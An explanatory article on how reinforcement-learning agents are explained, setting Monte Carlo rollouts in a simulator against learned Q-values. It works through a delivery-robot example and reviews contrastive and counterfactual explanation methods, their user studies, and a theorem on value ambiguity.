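# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents by simulating their future, and why the simulations can disagree with learned values

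## Policies, learned values and rollouts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent acts in an environment (such as a game, a warehouse or a road network), receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Nobody writes down reasons for its actions, so a person who wants to know why a trained agent turned left has to reconstruct them. One way is to copy the situation into a simulator, let the agent carry on from there many times, and look at what follows. Another is to consult an estimate that many agents learn in training of how much reward an action will bring. The two often disagree. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, attribute this to chance in the environment, differences between training and test, and biases in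 learning. Telling these causes apart requires knowing exactly what each method measures.

### States, rewards and the value of an action

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state $s$, a description of its situation, and takes an action $a$. The environment then produces a reward $r$, which is a single number, and a next state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this last condition as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that still matters for the future.

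The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be fixed (always brake at a red light) or random, in which case $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps after the next one counts about 37 per cent as much. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games or deliveries, and the sum stops when the episode ends.

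With these pieces, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that chance could bring, both in the environment and in the policy's own random choices. This is the true value: the average return that a stated policy would really obtain from that state and action in a stated environment. Both qualifiers matter, as a small example makes plain.

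A delivery robot must choose between a bridge and a road. The bridge earns +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while the road always earns +6. Either choice ends the delivery, and there is no discounting. The true value of the bridge is its average return, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the true value of the road is 6. A robot that maximises its average return therefore takes the bridge, even though this turns out worse than the road one time in ten. True values depend on the environment. If the probability of −20 were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the bridge's true value would be 4 and the road would be the better choice.

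One step before the fork, an action's true value depends on the policy the robot follows afterwards. Suppose the robot starts at a depot and drives from there to the fork for a reward of 0. Leaving the depot is worth 7 under a policy that takes the bridge, 6 under one that takes the road, and 6.5 under one that tosses a coin.

### Two ways to learn the number

The robot does not know the probability 0.9. It has to estimate values from experience, and what it arrives at is the learned value, or Q-value: its own estimate of the average return, produced by training. Yau and colleagues set out the two classic update rules together. In Q-learning, after each step,

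$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

and in the Monte Carlo method, after each complete episode,

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,G_t - Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Both rules move the old estimate towards a target, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a current estimate of 7 for the bridge, a successful crossing moves the estimate to 7.3 and a failure moves it to 4.3. At 4.3, a robot that picks the larger number switches to the road until further experience corrects the estimate. If $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of visits so far, the Monte Carlo estimate equals the average of the returns. With a constant $\alpha$, it is a weighted average that gives more weight to recent episodes.

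The two rules differ in their targets. The Monte Carlo target $G_t$ is a return that actually occurred. The Q-learning target combines one real reward with an estimate of everything that comes after, the largest Q-value in the next state. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping, which Sutton and Barto describe as learning "a guess from a guess". At the fork, the two targets are the same because the episode ends there and no later rewards need to be estimated. They can differ at the depot. Suppose the robot leaves the depot, takes the bridge and fails. The Monte Carlo target for leaving the depot is −20. The Q-learning target is 0 + max(7, 6) = 7, and the failure affects the depot's value only later, through the lowered estimate for the bridge.

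The maximum also means that Q-learning approximates the value of the best policy, which need not be the policy that produced the data. During training an agent must sometimes try actions that look inferior, or it would never learn about them. If the robot takes the road on half its training trips, the Monte Carlo average for leaving the depot tends to 6.5, the true value of the policy it followed. The Q-learning estimate tends to 7, because its target assumes the best action at the fork whatever the robot did. Sutton and Barto give an example on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where each step has a reward of −1, a fall has a reward of −100, and the agent picks a random action one time in ten. Q-learning found the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, so its agent kept falling off when it acted randomly. A second agent, whose updates used the actions it took, including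 the random ones, learned a longer, safer path and collected more reward over the training episodes.

Even without any choice of action, the same data can yield different learned values, depending on the learning rule. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, the learner sees eight episodes. One starts in state A, moves to B with reward 0 and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B; six end with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Everyone would value B at 3/4. The Monte Carlo estimate for A is 0, since the only return observed from A was 0. A bootstrapping method that goes over the same eight episodes until its estimates settle gives A a value of 3/4, since A always led to B. The Monte Carlo estimate fits the data without error, but Sutton and Barto expect the bootstrapped estimate to predict better if the process is Markov.

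Both rules are reasonable. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn at every step, without waiting for an outcome that may be hours away or, in a task with no episodes, may never come. In a table with one entry per state and action, Q-learning provably converges to the values of the best policy if the agent keeps updating every entry and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Monte Carlo estimates don't depend on one another, and the typical error of an average of $n$ independent returns falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the subject by dividing methods into those that use complete sampled returns and those that use one-step bootstrapped targets. Large problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network computes the values instead. Updating the estimate for one state then also changes the estimates for many others, including states the agent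 has never visited.

### What a rollout is

A rollout is one simulated run of the agent from a chosen state, including the actions, states and rewards that follow. According to Sutton and Barto, the word comes from backgammon, where players estimated how good a position was by playing it out to the end many times, with new dice rolls each time.

1. Set the simulator to the state in question, say the robot at the fork with its present load and battery charge.
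2. Take the first action. Either the policy chooses it or the person forces it.
3. From the next state on, let the policy choose every action, while the simulator supplies each new state and reward.
4. Record all of it, and add up the rewards, with any discounting, into the return of the run.
5. Stop when the episode ends. If the task has no natural end, stop after a fixed number of steps or once discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible.

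Forcing the first action is what makes comparison possible. A robot with a fixed policy that prefers the bridge will take the bridge in every unforced rollout, and a thousand of them contain no information about the road. After the forced step the policy takes over again, so the run matches the definition of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ term by term: this state, this action, then this policy. The mean over $K$ runs,

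$$\bar{G}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)},$$

is therefore a Monte Carlo estimate of the true value in the simulator. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same formula for the value of a state and notes that the estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average, though any particular batch of runs may miss. That holds for complete runs. If someone cuts the runs short to save time, the mean leaves out whatever came later. A common repair is to add a stored value estimate at the cut, but then the rollouts partly repeat the learned value and no longer check it independently.

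Rollouts made after training also differ from Monte Carlo learning during training, although both average returns in the same way. The agent's policy keeps changing as it learns, so its running average includes returns from many policies, including poor early ones, while rollouts of the trained agent all come from one policy.

The procedure needs the policy and a simulator that a person can set to a chosen state. The simulator can be a copy of the environment or a world model, which is a simulator learned from data. It only has to produce samples, not probabilities. In blackjack, for example, dealing simulated hands is easy, while working out the exact odds of each outcome is laborious and prone to error. It is harder to find a simulator that can start from any state. Video games and physics engines usually can, but a real street cannot be used this way because no one can put the traffic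 back where it was a minute ago. The simulator must also include everything the agent cannot change at will, since Sutton and Barto count all of it as part of the environment. For a robot, that includes its own motors and sensors.

A world model must also predict states in the form in which the agent receives them, because otherwise the policy can't use them as input. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) point this out in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they ran trained agents inside learned models of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, to forecast the agents' actions. Predicting states in that form is feasible in Sokoban, but for a car that steers by camera, the model would have to generate convincing future images, and the researchers doubt that the approach suits such cases.

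The list of requirements does not include a learned value. One can roll out an agent that has none.

### Q-values that choose and critics that do not

Whether the learned value affects an agent's behaviour depends on how the agent works. After Q-learning, the policy is usually the table or network of Q-values itself, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value in each state. At the fork, the robot takes the bridge because its estimate for the bridge, 7, is higher than its estimate for the road. If training had left the bridge at 5, the robot would take the road. The learned value is therefore part of the cause of the action, and an error in it can fully explain a bad choice.

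Other agents keep two separate components. In actor–critic methods the actor is the policy, with parameters of its own, and the critic is a learned value function that guides the actor's training. After each training step the critic supplies an error signal,

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s)$ is its estimate of the return from state $s$. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes the signal as a measure of how much better or worse a step went than expected. If $\delta_t$ is positive, the update makes the action just taken more probable in that state; if negative, less. Once training is over, the actor chooses alone. An engineer could delete the critic from the deployed robot and it would go on driving exactly as before.

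That changes what a learned value can explain. A critic that overrates the bridge may have pushed the policy towards it during training, but the robot does not consult the critic at the fork, so correcting the critic after training would not change what the robot does. A critic of this common kind also gives one number for the fork as a whole, with no separate values for the bridge and the road. To compare the two actions, a person has to look at the states each leads to or train an additional estimate.

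Some agents fall between these types. MuZero, one of the agents that Chung and colleagues tested, searches ahead in its learned model before every move, using predicted rewards and values to guide the search. It then takes the action that the search visited most often, so its values influence the choice but don't determine it. The simulated futures in this search are also called rollouts, but they are part of how the agent chooses a move. They include moves it may never make, and the agent searches afresh at the next step. Only running the trained agent itself, including its search at every step, produces a sample of what it would do.

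### Two numbers for one bridge

Suppose a team has trained the delivery robot by Q-learning, and its learned value for the bridge is 7. A customer asks why the robot goes that way. The team starts a simulator at the fork, makes the robot take the bridge, and runs a batch of rollouts. Their mean return is 1, which is the result when three crossings in ten fail. The value gap, meaning the learned value minus the mean return of the rollouts from the same state and action, is 6. The bridge is one point better than the road according to the learned value, but five points worse according to the rollouts.

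The rollouts average 1 and the learned value is 7, but these numbers alone don't show which one a person should believe, or about what. Neither comes with a record of which bridge produced it or how much luck affected it. Someone can watch the events in the rollouts, but that doesn't supply the missing information. The 7 matches the true value worked out above, but that calculation assumes a bridge that fails one time in ten.

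## Explaining an action by simulating what follows

A customer who wants to know why the delivery robot takes the bridge could watch some rollouts, but each is a list of coordinates, sensor readings and rewards. The customer would have to work out what matters in it and what would have happened on the road. To spare people this work, *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposed turning simulated futures into sentences and comparing them with what would have followed from the behaviour the person expected. Many later designs keep this plan and change one part of it.

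### From simulated steps to a sentence

The running example is a grid. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right, past a forest, some traps and a monster that approaches once the agent enters its area. Every step carries a small penalty, and a forest tile carries a somewhat larger one. Entering a trap or a tile next to the monster brings a large penalty and ends the episode, while reaching the goal brings a large reward. The agent observes its own coordinates and whether a forest, trap or monster is on an adjacent tile. Its moves usually have the intended result, but not always.

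The simulator here is a transition model $T$, either known or learned from data, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action. Any errors in a learned one carry over into every explanation. A rollout of $n$ steps from the present state $s_t$ is then the sequence

$$\tau(s_t,\pi) = \{(s_0,a_0),\dots,(s_n,a_n) \mid T,\pi\}, \qquad s_0 = s_t.$$

To get a single path, van der Waa and colleagues follow the most probable transition at each step. This path, $\tau^*$, leaves out every less likely event, such as a failed crossing. In the original paper, $\gamma$ denotes the trajectory and $\lambda$ denotes the discount factor.

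Next comes a translation. A function $\mathbf{k}$, made up of yes-or-no classifiers, turns each state into concepts that a person would use: next to a forest, next to a wall, next to a trap. Another function, $\mathbf{t}$, takes the concepts and the action and predicts outcomes, which in the grid are being at the goal, in a trap, next to the monster or in the forest. The developer marks each outcome as good or bad. The classifiers can learn while the agent explores, but the agent never uses them. It learns from states, actions and rewards as it would have done anyway, so the translation works with any learning algorithm. The result is a path in human terms,

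$$\text{Path}(s_t,\pi) = \{(c_0,o_0),\dots,(c_n,o_n)\}, \qquad c_i = \mathbf{k}(s_i),\quad o_i = \mathbf{t}(s_i,a_i).$$

A template then turns it into sentences. For the grid, they might begin "For the next eight actions I will mostly move up" and then list the situations the agent will meet and the good and bad outcomes. Another template lists less common actions and the situations in which the agent takes each one.

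The word "I" in these sentences is misleading, because the transition model and the classifiers produced everything on the list, and an ordinary Q-learning agent contains neither. Van der Waa and colleagues wanted users to learn which outcomes the agent expects, but users get a simulator's forecast of what the agent's policy will lead to. The sentence about the bridge would be the same even if training had left the robot with far too high a value for the bridge.

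### Building the alternative

People rarely ask why an agent did something without having an alternative in mind. In the grid, someone might ask why the agent moves up and then right, when it could have gone right until it hit a wall and then up. The agent's actual behaviour is called the fact, and the alternative is the foil. The obvious way to simulate a foil is to force the agent through the listed moves. Van der Waa and colleagues decided against this because the agent's own way of choosing actions would then play no part. They alter its values instead:

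$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a).$$

Here $Q_t$ holds the learned values and $Q_I$ is a bonus for the actions in the question. The agent then chooses actions by $Q_f$ in its usual way, which gives the foil policy $\pi_f$. The delivery robot's learned values are 7 for the bridge and 6 for the road, so a bonus of 1.1 raises the road to 7.1 and the robot chooses it. In the grid, the bonus depends on the concepts. It goes to "right" until the classifier detects a wall on that side, and to "up" from then on.

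The bonus values come from a short round of extra training inside the simulator, with an artificial reward for the foil action $a_f$ in each simulated state $s_i$:

$$R_I(s_i,a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\, w(s_i,s_t)\,\big[R(s_i,a_f) - R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon), \qquad w(s_i,s_t) = e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}.$$

The action $a_t$ is the one the agent would have taken, $\epsilon$ sets how strongly the foil should be preferred, and $\gamma_f$ is a discount factor for the bonus alone. The weight $w$ shrinks as the distance $d$ from the state in question grows, from 1 at that state to about 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$, 0.02 at $2\sigma$ and almost zero at $3\sigma$. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first, then gradually returns to the actions the agent would normally choose. As a rule of thumb, the simulation should run for at least $3\sigma$ steps.

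As printed, the reward formula doesn't do what the text around it describes. Suppose an open tile gives a reward of −1 and a forest tile gives −2, and someone asks why the agent did not go through the forest. The bracket is then −2 − (−1) = −1, so the bonus is a penalty and pushes the agent further from the forest. Reversing the difference fixes the sign, but the bonus has to outweigh a gap in long-run value, which may be much larger than a gap in immediate reward. According to the text, setting $\gamma_f = 0$ also forces the foil action near the starting state, but the factor $\gamma_f/\gamma$ is then zero, and so is the bonus. These problems don't invalidate the idea, but anyone implementing it would have to choose the bonus differently.

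A more basic limitation is that the foil policy depends on the learned values. Where the bonus is small, $Q_t$ determines the agent's actions, so any errors in $Q_t$ affect them. The construction also needs a separate value for each action, which the usual critic does not provide.

After simulating both policies, we can explain the agent's choice by comparing the resulting sets. The difference $\text{Path}(s_t,\pi_t) \setminus \text{Path}(s_t,\pi_f)$ contains what the agent's own policy leads to and the foil does not, while the symmetric difference contains what is unique to either. If both routes pass the forest but one ends at the goal and the other beside the monster, the explanation omits the forest and mentions only the endings, which keeps it short. But a set ignores order and repetition, so a route through one forest tile looks the same as a route through six, even though they earn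 the agent different rewards.

### What 82 people preferred

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the idea in an online survey of 82 people, who saw pairs of example explanations about the grid. Each explanation covered either the next action alone or the whole policy, and gave either all the consequences or only the contrast with the second-best option. Participants picked the explanation that better helped them understand the agent, then indicated which properties guided their choice: length, amount of information, actions or strategy, near or distant consequences. They favoured explanations that covered strategy and gave plenty of information.

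Participants did not have to predict what the agent would do, so the survey measured their preferences, and whether they understood the agent any better remains unknown. The researchers add that the grid was so simple that the best next move was mostly obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem trivial. The participants' preference for ample information also fits poorly with the method's final step, which removes everything the two paths share.

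One practical obstacle is that someone has to translate each question into a bonus. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to interpret the questions instead. Its agent controls the voltages of two pumps in a system of four connected water tanks, and an operator types questions about it. The operator can ask about three kinds of alternative. The first is a different action held for a period of time. The second is a different style, such as "conservative" or "aggressive", which the system implements by damping or exaggerating the agent's changes. With a damping factor of 0.5, if the agent raises a voltage from 4 to 6, the conservative alternative raises it to 5. The third is a new controller, such as a simple on–off rule, for which the language model writes the code. The system then simulates the alternative and compares the resulting water levels and rewards.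 This method doesn't add anything to Q-values, so it suits agents with a separate actor. Kim and colleagues report that the system chose the right explanation tool for 96.7 per cent of questions, which measures how well it interprets questions, not how well operators understand the answers.

### Both outcomes on one screen

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, dispensed with sentences altogether. Their method, COViz, shows a video of what the agent did and overlays what it would have done after a different first action. The procedure is close to the forced rollout described earlier:

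1. Run the trained agent. In every state it reaches, note the action it prefers and an alternative, by default its second choice.
2. Take the alternative, then let the policy continue for $k$ further steps (seven in the experiments) and store the result.
3. Reset the simulator to the original state, take the preferred action and move on.

A long run yields far more pairs than anyone could watch, so COViz ranks them by the difference in value between their end states, $|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})|$, where $p$ marks the agent's choice, $q$ marks the alternative, and $V$ is the agent's own learned value function. The videos show simulated events, but which ones people see depends on the agent's learned estimates. If the agent badly misjudges a situation, the ranking may leave out the pair that would have exposed the mistake.

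The researchers tested COViz on a simulated motorway. They trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. One received 8 for the right-most lane, 3 for a lane change and 1 for speed; another received 8 for speed, 5 for lane changes and 1 for the right-most lane. Participants watched four scenes per agent, then judged which of two kinds of reward the agent prioritised. Some also saw a reward decomposition, a bar chart that splits an action's learned value into the part due to each kind of reward.

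In the first study, with 115 people after exclusions, each participant saw one type of explanation. Those who watched only a summary of the agent's driving gave the correct answer 31 per cent of the time. The figure was 42 per cent with COViz, 45 with the bar charts and 64 with both. In the second study, 49 people used all three kinds of explanation, and were correct 40 per cent of the time with COViz, 48 with the bar charts and 63 with both. The combination was significantly better than either part in both studies, while COViz and the bar charts did not differ significantly.

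Someone who guesses between two options is right half the time, and only the combination of the two methods beats that. Amitai and colleagues describe each method as better than random guessing even when used alone, which could be true only if the questionnaire offered some further answer. The gain from combining them is the more reliable finding, and it is informative because the two parts come from different sources. To identify what the agent was trying to achieve, people needed both the video, which shows what follows in the simulator, and the bars, which show what the agent learned to value.

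The combination helped participants most in the second study, but 53 per cent ranked it last and 57 per cent ranked COViz first. In the first study, people who saw only the summary gave the highest average satisfaction rating, though the differences were not significant. A preference survey like the 2018 one could easily have led to the choice of a less helpful explanation.

Forcing only one action is a weakness of COViz. On a motorway, a car that has moved one lane to the left can move back at the next step. When the researchers picked scenes by the gap between the Q-values of different actions, the agents returned to their original course so quickly that the two videos were almost identical. They suggest that future work force a sequence of actions. Van der Waa's distance-weighted bonus and the held actions in *TalkToAgent* are two ways of doing so, but each additional forced step makes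 the run less informative about the agent's own policy.

Sometimes the alternative turns out better than the agent's choice. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) generated alternatives to runs of two standard control tasks, one of which is landing a spacecraft. Every alternative was worse when the runs were selected by a new importance score, but several were better when the runs were selected by the usual gap between Q-values. The paper counts this against the usual score because it gives a "confusing or incorrect explanation". That seems the wrong conclusion for anyone who wants to find the agent's faults, since a better alternative is evidence that the agent chose badly. A score that screens out such cases will make the agent look better than it is.

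### Starting from a different state

All these methods start from a state that the agent reached by itself. A well-trained agent may take the same route every time, in which case its rollouts never cover the rest of the map. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, interrupt the agent at a random moment and hand control to an exploration policy, which takes it somewhere unusual. The agent's own policy then resumes, and the video shows only this last part. Because the agent travels to each starting point, all of them are reachable. Placing it directly in a random state would be simpler, but many such states could never occur.

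The test took place in a small world of four connected rooms. Participants watched ten videos and then answered ten questions about the agent's behaviour when it started in a different room. In one task, they picked the agent's real continuation out of three. People who had seen the unusual starting points chose correctly 36.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for those who had seen moments when the agent was most certain of its action and 4 per cent for those who had seen randomly chosen runs.

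The difference is statistically significant, but there were only ten people in each group, and guessing would have scored 33.3 per cent. People who watched the new videos did barely better than that. The ordinary videos misled people, probably because they came from the room where the agent normally succeeds, and one of the false continuations was always successful. In the other task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the three groups scored between 63 and 69 per cent, with no significant difference. The evidence that unusual starting points help is therefore weak, though there is slightly better evidence that typical rollouts can give a false impression of behaviour elsewhere.

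A person who wanted the robot to take the road may care less about what would have happened there than about what would have made the robot choose it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to answer the second question. The agent learns a world model during training. A second model, trained alongside it on the same records in reverse order, predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action between them. The world model first predicts where the desired action would have led. The reverse model then produces an image of the state that should have come before. The paper presents this image as the world in which the agent would have acted as the person wished.

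The experiment used a two-dimensional kitchen game in which an agent makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. The researchers deliberately overtrained the agents on one fixed layout, then moved, blocked or removed something. Seventy participants saw a video and four snapshots of the agent failing, and had to identify the cause by combining one of four objects with one of four verb phrases. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw, beside each snapshot, an image of what the agent would have needed to see. They found the cause in 64.9 per cent of cases, compared with 26.5 per cent for the other 33, and took no longer. They also reported more trust and less mental effort.

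This is the largest benefit in any of these experiments, and the set-up favoured it. An agent trained on only one layout produces a very definite picture of how things should look, so any change stands out. An agent trained on thousands of kitchens might produce a much vaguer one. The comparison group received no explanation, so the study doesn't show whether the reverse model beats an ordinary rollout. The reverse model also learns to reconstruct earlier images, and that training doesn't guarantee that the policy would choose the desired action in the state the model produces. Researchers could easily check this by giving the state to the policy and seeing which action it chooses.

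Some of the methods in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) make this check. The researchers' software explains an agent that moves bicycles between five docking stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Three of the methods look for nearby states where the agent would decide differently by running the environment forward from the present state or from a few steps earlier. A fourth uses a trained generator instead of simulation. The three searches took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, and every state they found was physically possible. The generator took less than a millisecond, after some 16 hours of preparation, but 18 per cent of its states broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold. The researchers also had to modify the simulator so that it could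 start from an arbitrary state.

### Does contrast help?

The case for contrast comes from research on how people explain things to one another. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks why a barn caught fire. The answer "Because it had oxygen in it" is true but doesn't help, since the neighbouring barns also had oxygen and did not burn. The person wants to know what was different about this barn. Similarly, an explanation for choosing the bridge should leave out everything that would also have happened on the road.

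Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether leaving information out of an explanation helps. Participants saw a position in a maze and predicted the agent's next move using a decision tree, a branching diagram of simple conditions. In the complete version, every branch ended in an action. In the contrastive version, some branches ended in "same as Alice". Alice was a player whose rule participants had already memorised. She moved up in the lower half of the maze, moved down in the upper half, and stayed put if blocked. Both versions came in a small size, with four or five end points, and a large size, with nine or ten.

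The contrastive trees never did significantly better than the complete ones on any measure, even when they were only about half the size. People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller of the two. They also found small complete trees easier to use. Accuracy was mostly above 80 per cent, with no significant differences.

When asked, 98 per cent of participants recalled Alice's rule correctly, so forgetting it was not the problem. Narayanan and colleagues suspect the problem was the extra effort of keeping a second policy in mind. They excluded 36 of their 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who coped well with such diagrams. The effort might be greater for others.

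The trees describe whole policies, and nobody in this study watched a rollout, so the result doesn't apply directly to COViz, which shows the alternative on screen and leaves nothing to memorise. It is much more relevant to the set difference of van der Waa and colleagues, which lists only what is unique to the agent's path and so works only if the listener already knows the rest. Contrast may still help with policies too large to show in full, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, and most policies of practical interest are that large. But the study does undermine the assumption that contrast helps merely because people like to explain things that way.

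Recent studies increasingly test what people can do with an explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred participants had to name the goal from an explanation, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants were right 53.0 per cent of the time when they saw a video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training, and 34.9 per cent when they saw a description and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. A verbal statement of the next action (28.7 per cent) and a map of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action (22.5 per cent) were no better than guessing.

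The video is a recording rather than a fresh rollout from the state in question, but like a rollout it shows what the agent goes on to do. The chart shows a forecast that the agent learned. Participants did well with the chart for only one goal, losing a life, where they scored 50.5 per cent, presumably because that goal alone has negative rewards and they could recognise it by the sign. For the other goals they scored close to chance. These results don't establish that behaviour is generally more informative than learned expectations, since a video is also much easier to take in than a chart of rewards, and participants rated the chart lowest for understanding.

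Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped them. They felt they understood the statement of the next action almost as well as the video (3.50 against 3.56 on a five-point scale), although it was barely more useful than guessing at random among four options. Those who were "very confident" in an answer based on the statement were right only 20.8 per cent of the time.

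Two further studies suggest that people benefit from explanations that give reasons as well as events. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a search-and-rescue map on which a team of agents had failed at a task, along with the unmet conditions. They then had to predict what would happen on another map, and they answered better with these explanations than with a baseline that covered each agent separately. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people who had a diagram of the causes behind an agent's decision scored higher on multiple-choice questions, though the researchers call their results exploratory. Both studies suggest that footage alone is not enough, but neither shows that explanations can do without simulation.

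### Measuring behaviour without running it

In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues observe that a single action is often the wrong thing to explain. Suppose a music service plays the same song in response to one request in ten. The song is a reasonable choice each time, and a rollout from any one of those moments would show nothing wrong, but the song's frequency still needs explaining.

They therefore define a behaviour as a number computed from the policy, $m(\pi)$, which is larger the more strongly the policy shows that behaviour. For tailgating, one would collect a fixed set of situations $\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}$ in which the car is close behind another and average the probability that it fails to slow down:

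$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\big[\,1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid s)\,\big].$$

Contrast fits into the same scheme. "Why overtake and not stay in lane?" becomes a question about why $\pi(\text{overtake}|s) - \pi(\text{stay}|s)$ is large.

The calculation uses the policy's action probabilities in the chosen situations and needs no simulator, so it takes little compute. Its result also doesn't vary by chance, as the results of a batch of rollouts do. Researchers can also calculate how a small change to the policy's parameters would change $m$. Rachum and colleagues argue that existing methods could use this to trace a behaviour back to the pieces of training experience that strengthened it, which would explain the behaviour in a way that no rollout does. They have not built such a method or tested the idea on users.

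The drawback is that $m$ doesn't take consequences into account. For the delivery robot, the probability of choosing the bridge minus that of choosing the road is 1, whether the bridge fails one time in ten or every time. Someone must already know which actions to count and in which situations. In their own demonstration, the researchers measured a tendency to cause collisions using six motorway scenes, found in recorded runs, in which the agent had crashed within two steps. The choice of scenes also matters. A measure that looks for a lane change 20 metres behind the next car will miss a driver that overtakes just as often but waits until the gap is 10 metres. Behaviour measures and rollouts complement each other, because the runs show that something goes wrong and the measure shows how strongly the policy tends towards it.

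### The same runs from different reasons

The team can answer the customer's practical question with rollouts. In their simulator, three in ten bridge crossings fail, while every delivery by road succeeds. The customer can act on these results without knowing anything about the robot's training.

The robot's preference for the bridge comes from its learned values and the experience that produced them, which simulated futures don't show. Imagine two robots that take the bridge at the fork and behave identically everywhere else. One has learned values of 7 for the bridge and 6 for the road. The other has learned 7 and −50, because the road was flooded the few times it went that way. Since their policies are the same, the simulator produces the same spread of futures for both, from any state and after any forced action. But if both were still learning, the first would switch to the road after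 a slightly disappointing crossing, while the second would avoid the road long after the flood had gone.

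## What the agent learned to expect

To tell the two robots apart, a person has to examine their learned values. But if a customer asks why the robot takes the bridge, the answer "7" explains little, because the customer wants to know which events the 7 stands for. Yau and colleagues made this question the title of their paper, and argued that in general nobody can answer it after training unless the training program kept extra records.

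Words such as "think" and "expect" are shorthand here. A table of Q-values stores averages of past rewards and of other Q-values, with no representation of future events. The agent's "expectation" is the mix of later events that contributed to those averages.

### Many futures, one number

Q-learning keeps one number for each state and action, the discounted sum of future rewards, and different mixtures of future events can add up to the same sum. If two agents have equal Q-values but their training contained quite different events, a procedure that receives only the Q-values must therefore give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

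Crossing the bridge earns +10 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, so its value is 7. A bridge that never fails but is sometimes congested, earning +10 on two crossings in three and only +1 on the third, also has a value of 7 (2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1). A customer sending glassware would care a great deal about the difference, which can't be seen from the learned value.

Yau and colleagues prove their theorem, which concerns what they call value ambiguity, with an example of just three states. Here is a minimal version of such an example. The agent starts in state A and has one available action, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to B or C. From either of these, one more action earns 0 and ends the episode. Suppose one agent trains where A always leads to B, and another trains where A always leads to C. Both end up with the same table:

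| State | Learned value | Visits per episode, first agent | Visits per episode, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The values for B and C are zero whether or not the agent ever went there, so they can't be used to tell which of these states it visited. The policies are also identical, since neither agent has a choice. A third agent, trained where a coin toss decides between B and C, would have the same table.

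Ambiguity can also arise within one fixed environment. If the agent could choose between B and C and both were worth the same, several policies would be equally good and share the same values. Which one the agent chooses would depend on its tie-breaking rule, which the Q-values do not include.

### How far the theorem reaches

A reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, objected that a single counterexample doesn't show that explanation after the fact is never possible. That is right, but one counterexample is enough to prove the theorem, which is that no procedure can recover the expected future from the Q-values of every agent. A procedure may still work for some agents, as it does in the original bridge example. If the only possible rewards are +10 and −20, and p is the probability of getting +10, then a learned value of 7 means that 10p − 20(1 −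 p) = 7. The only solution is p = 0.9, so anyone who knows the rewards can work out that the expected failure rate is 10%. Adding the slow crossing as a third possible outcome makes the learned value ambiguous.

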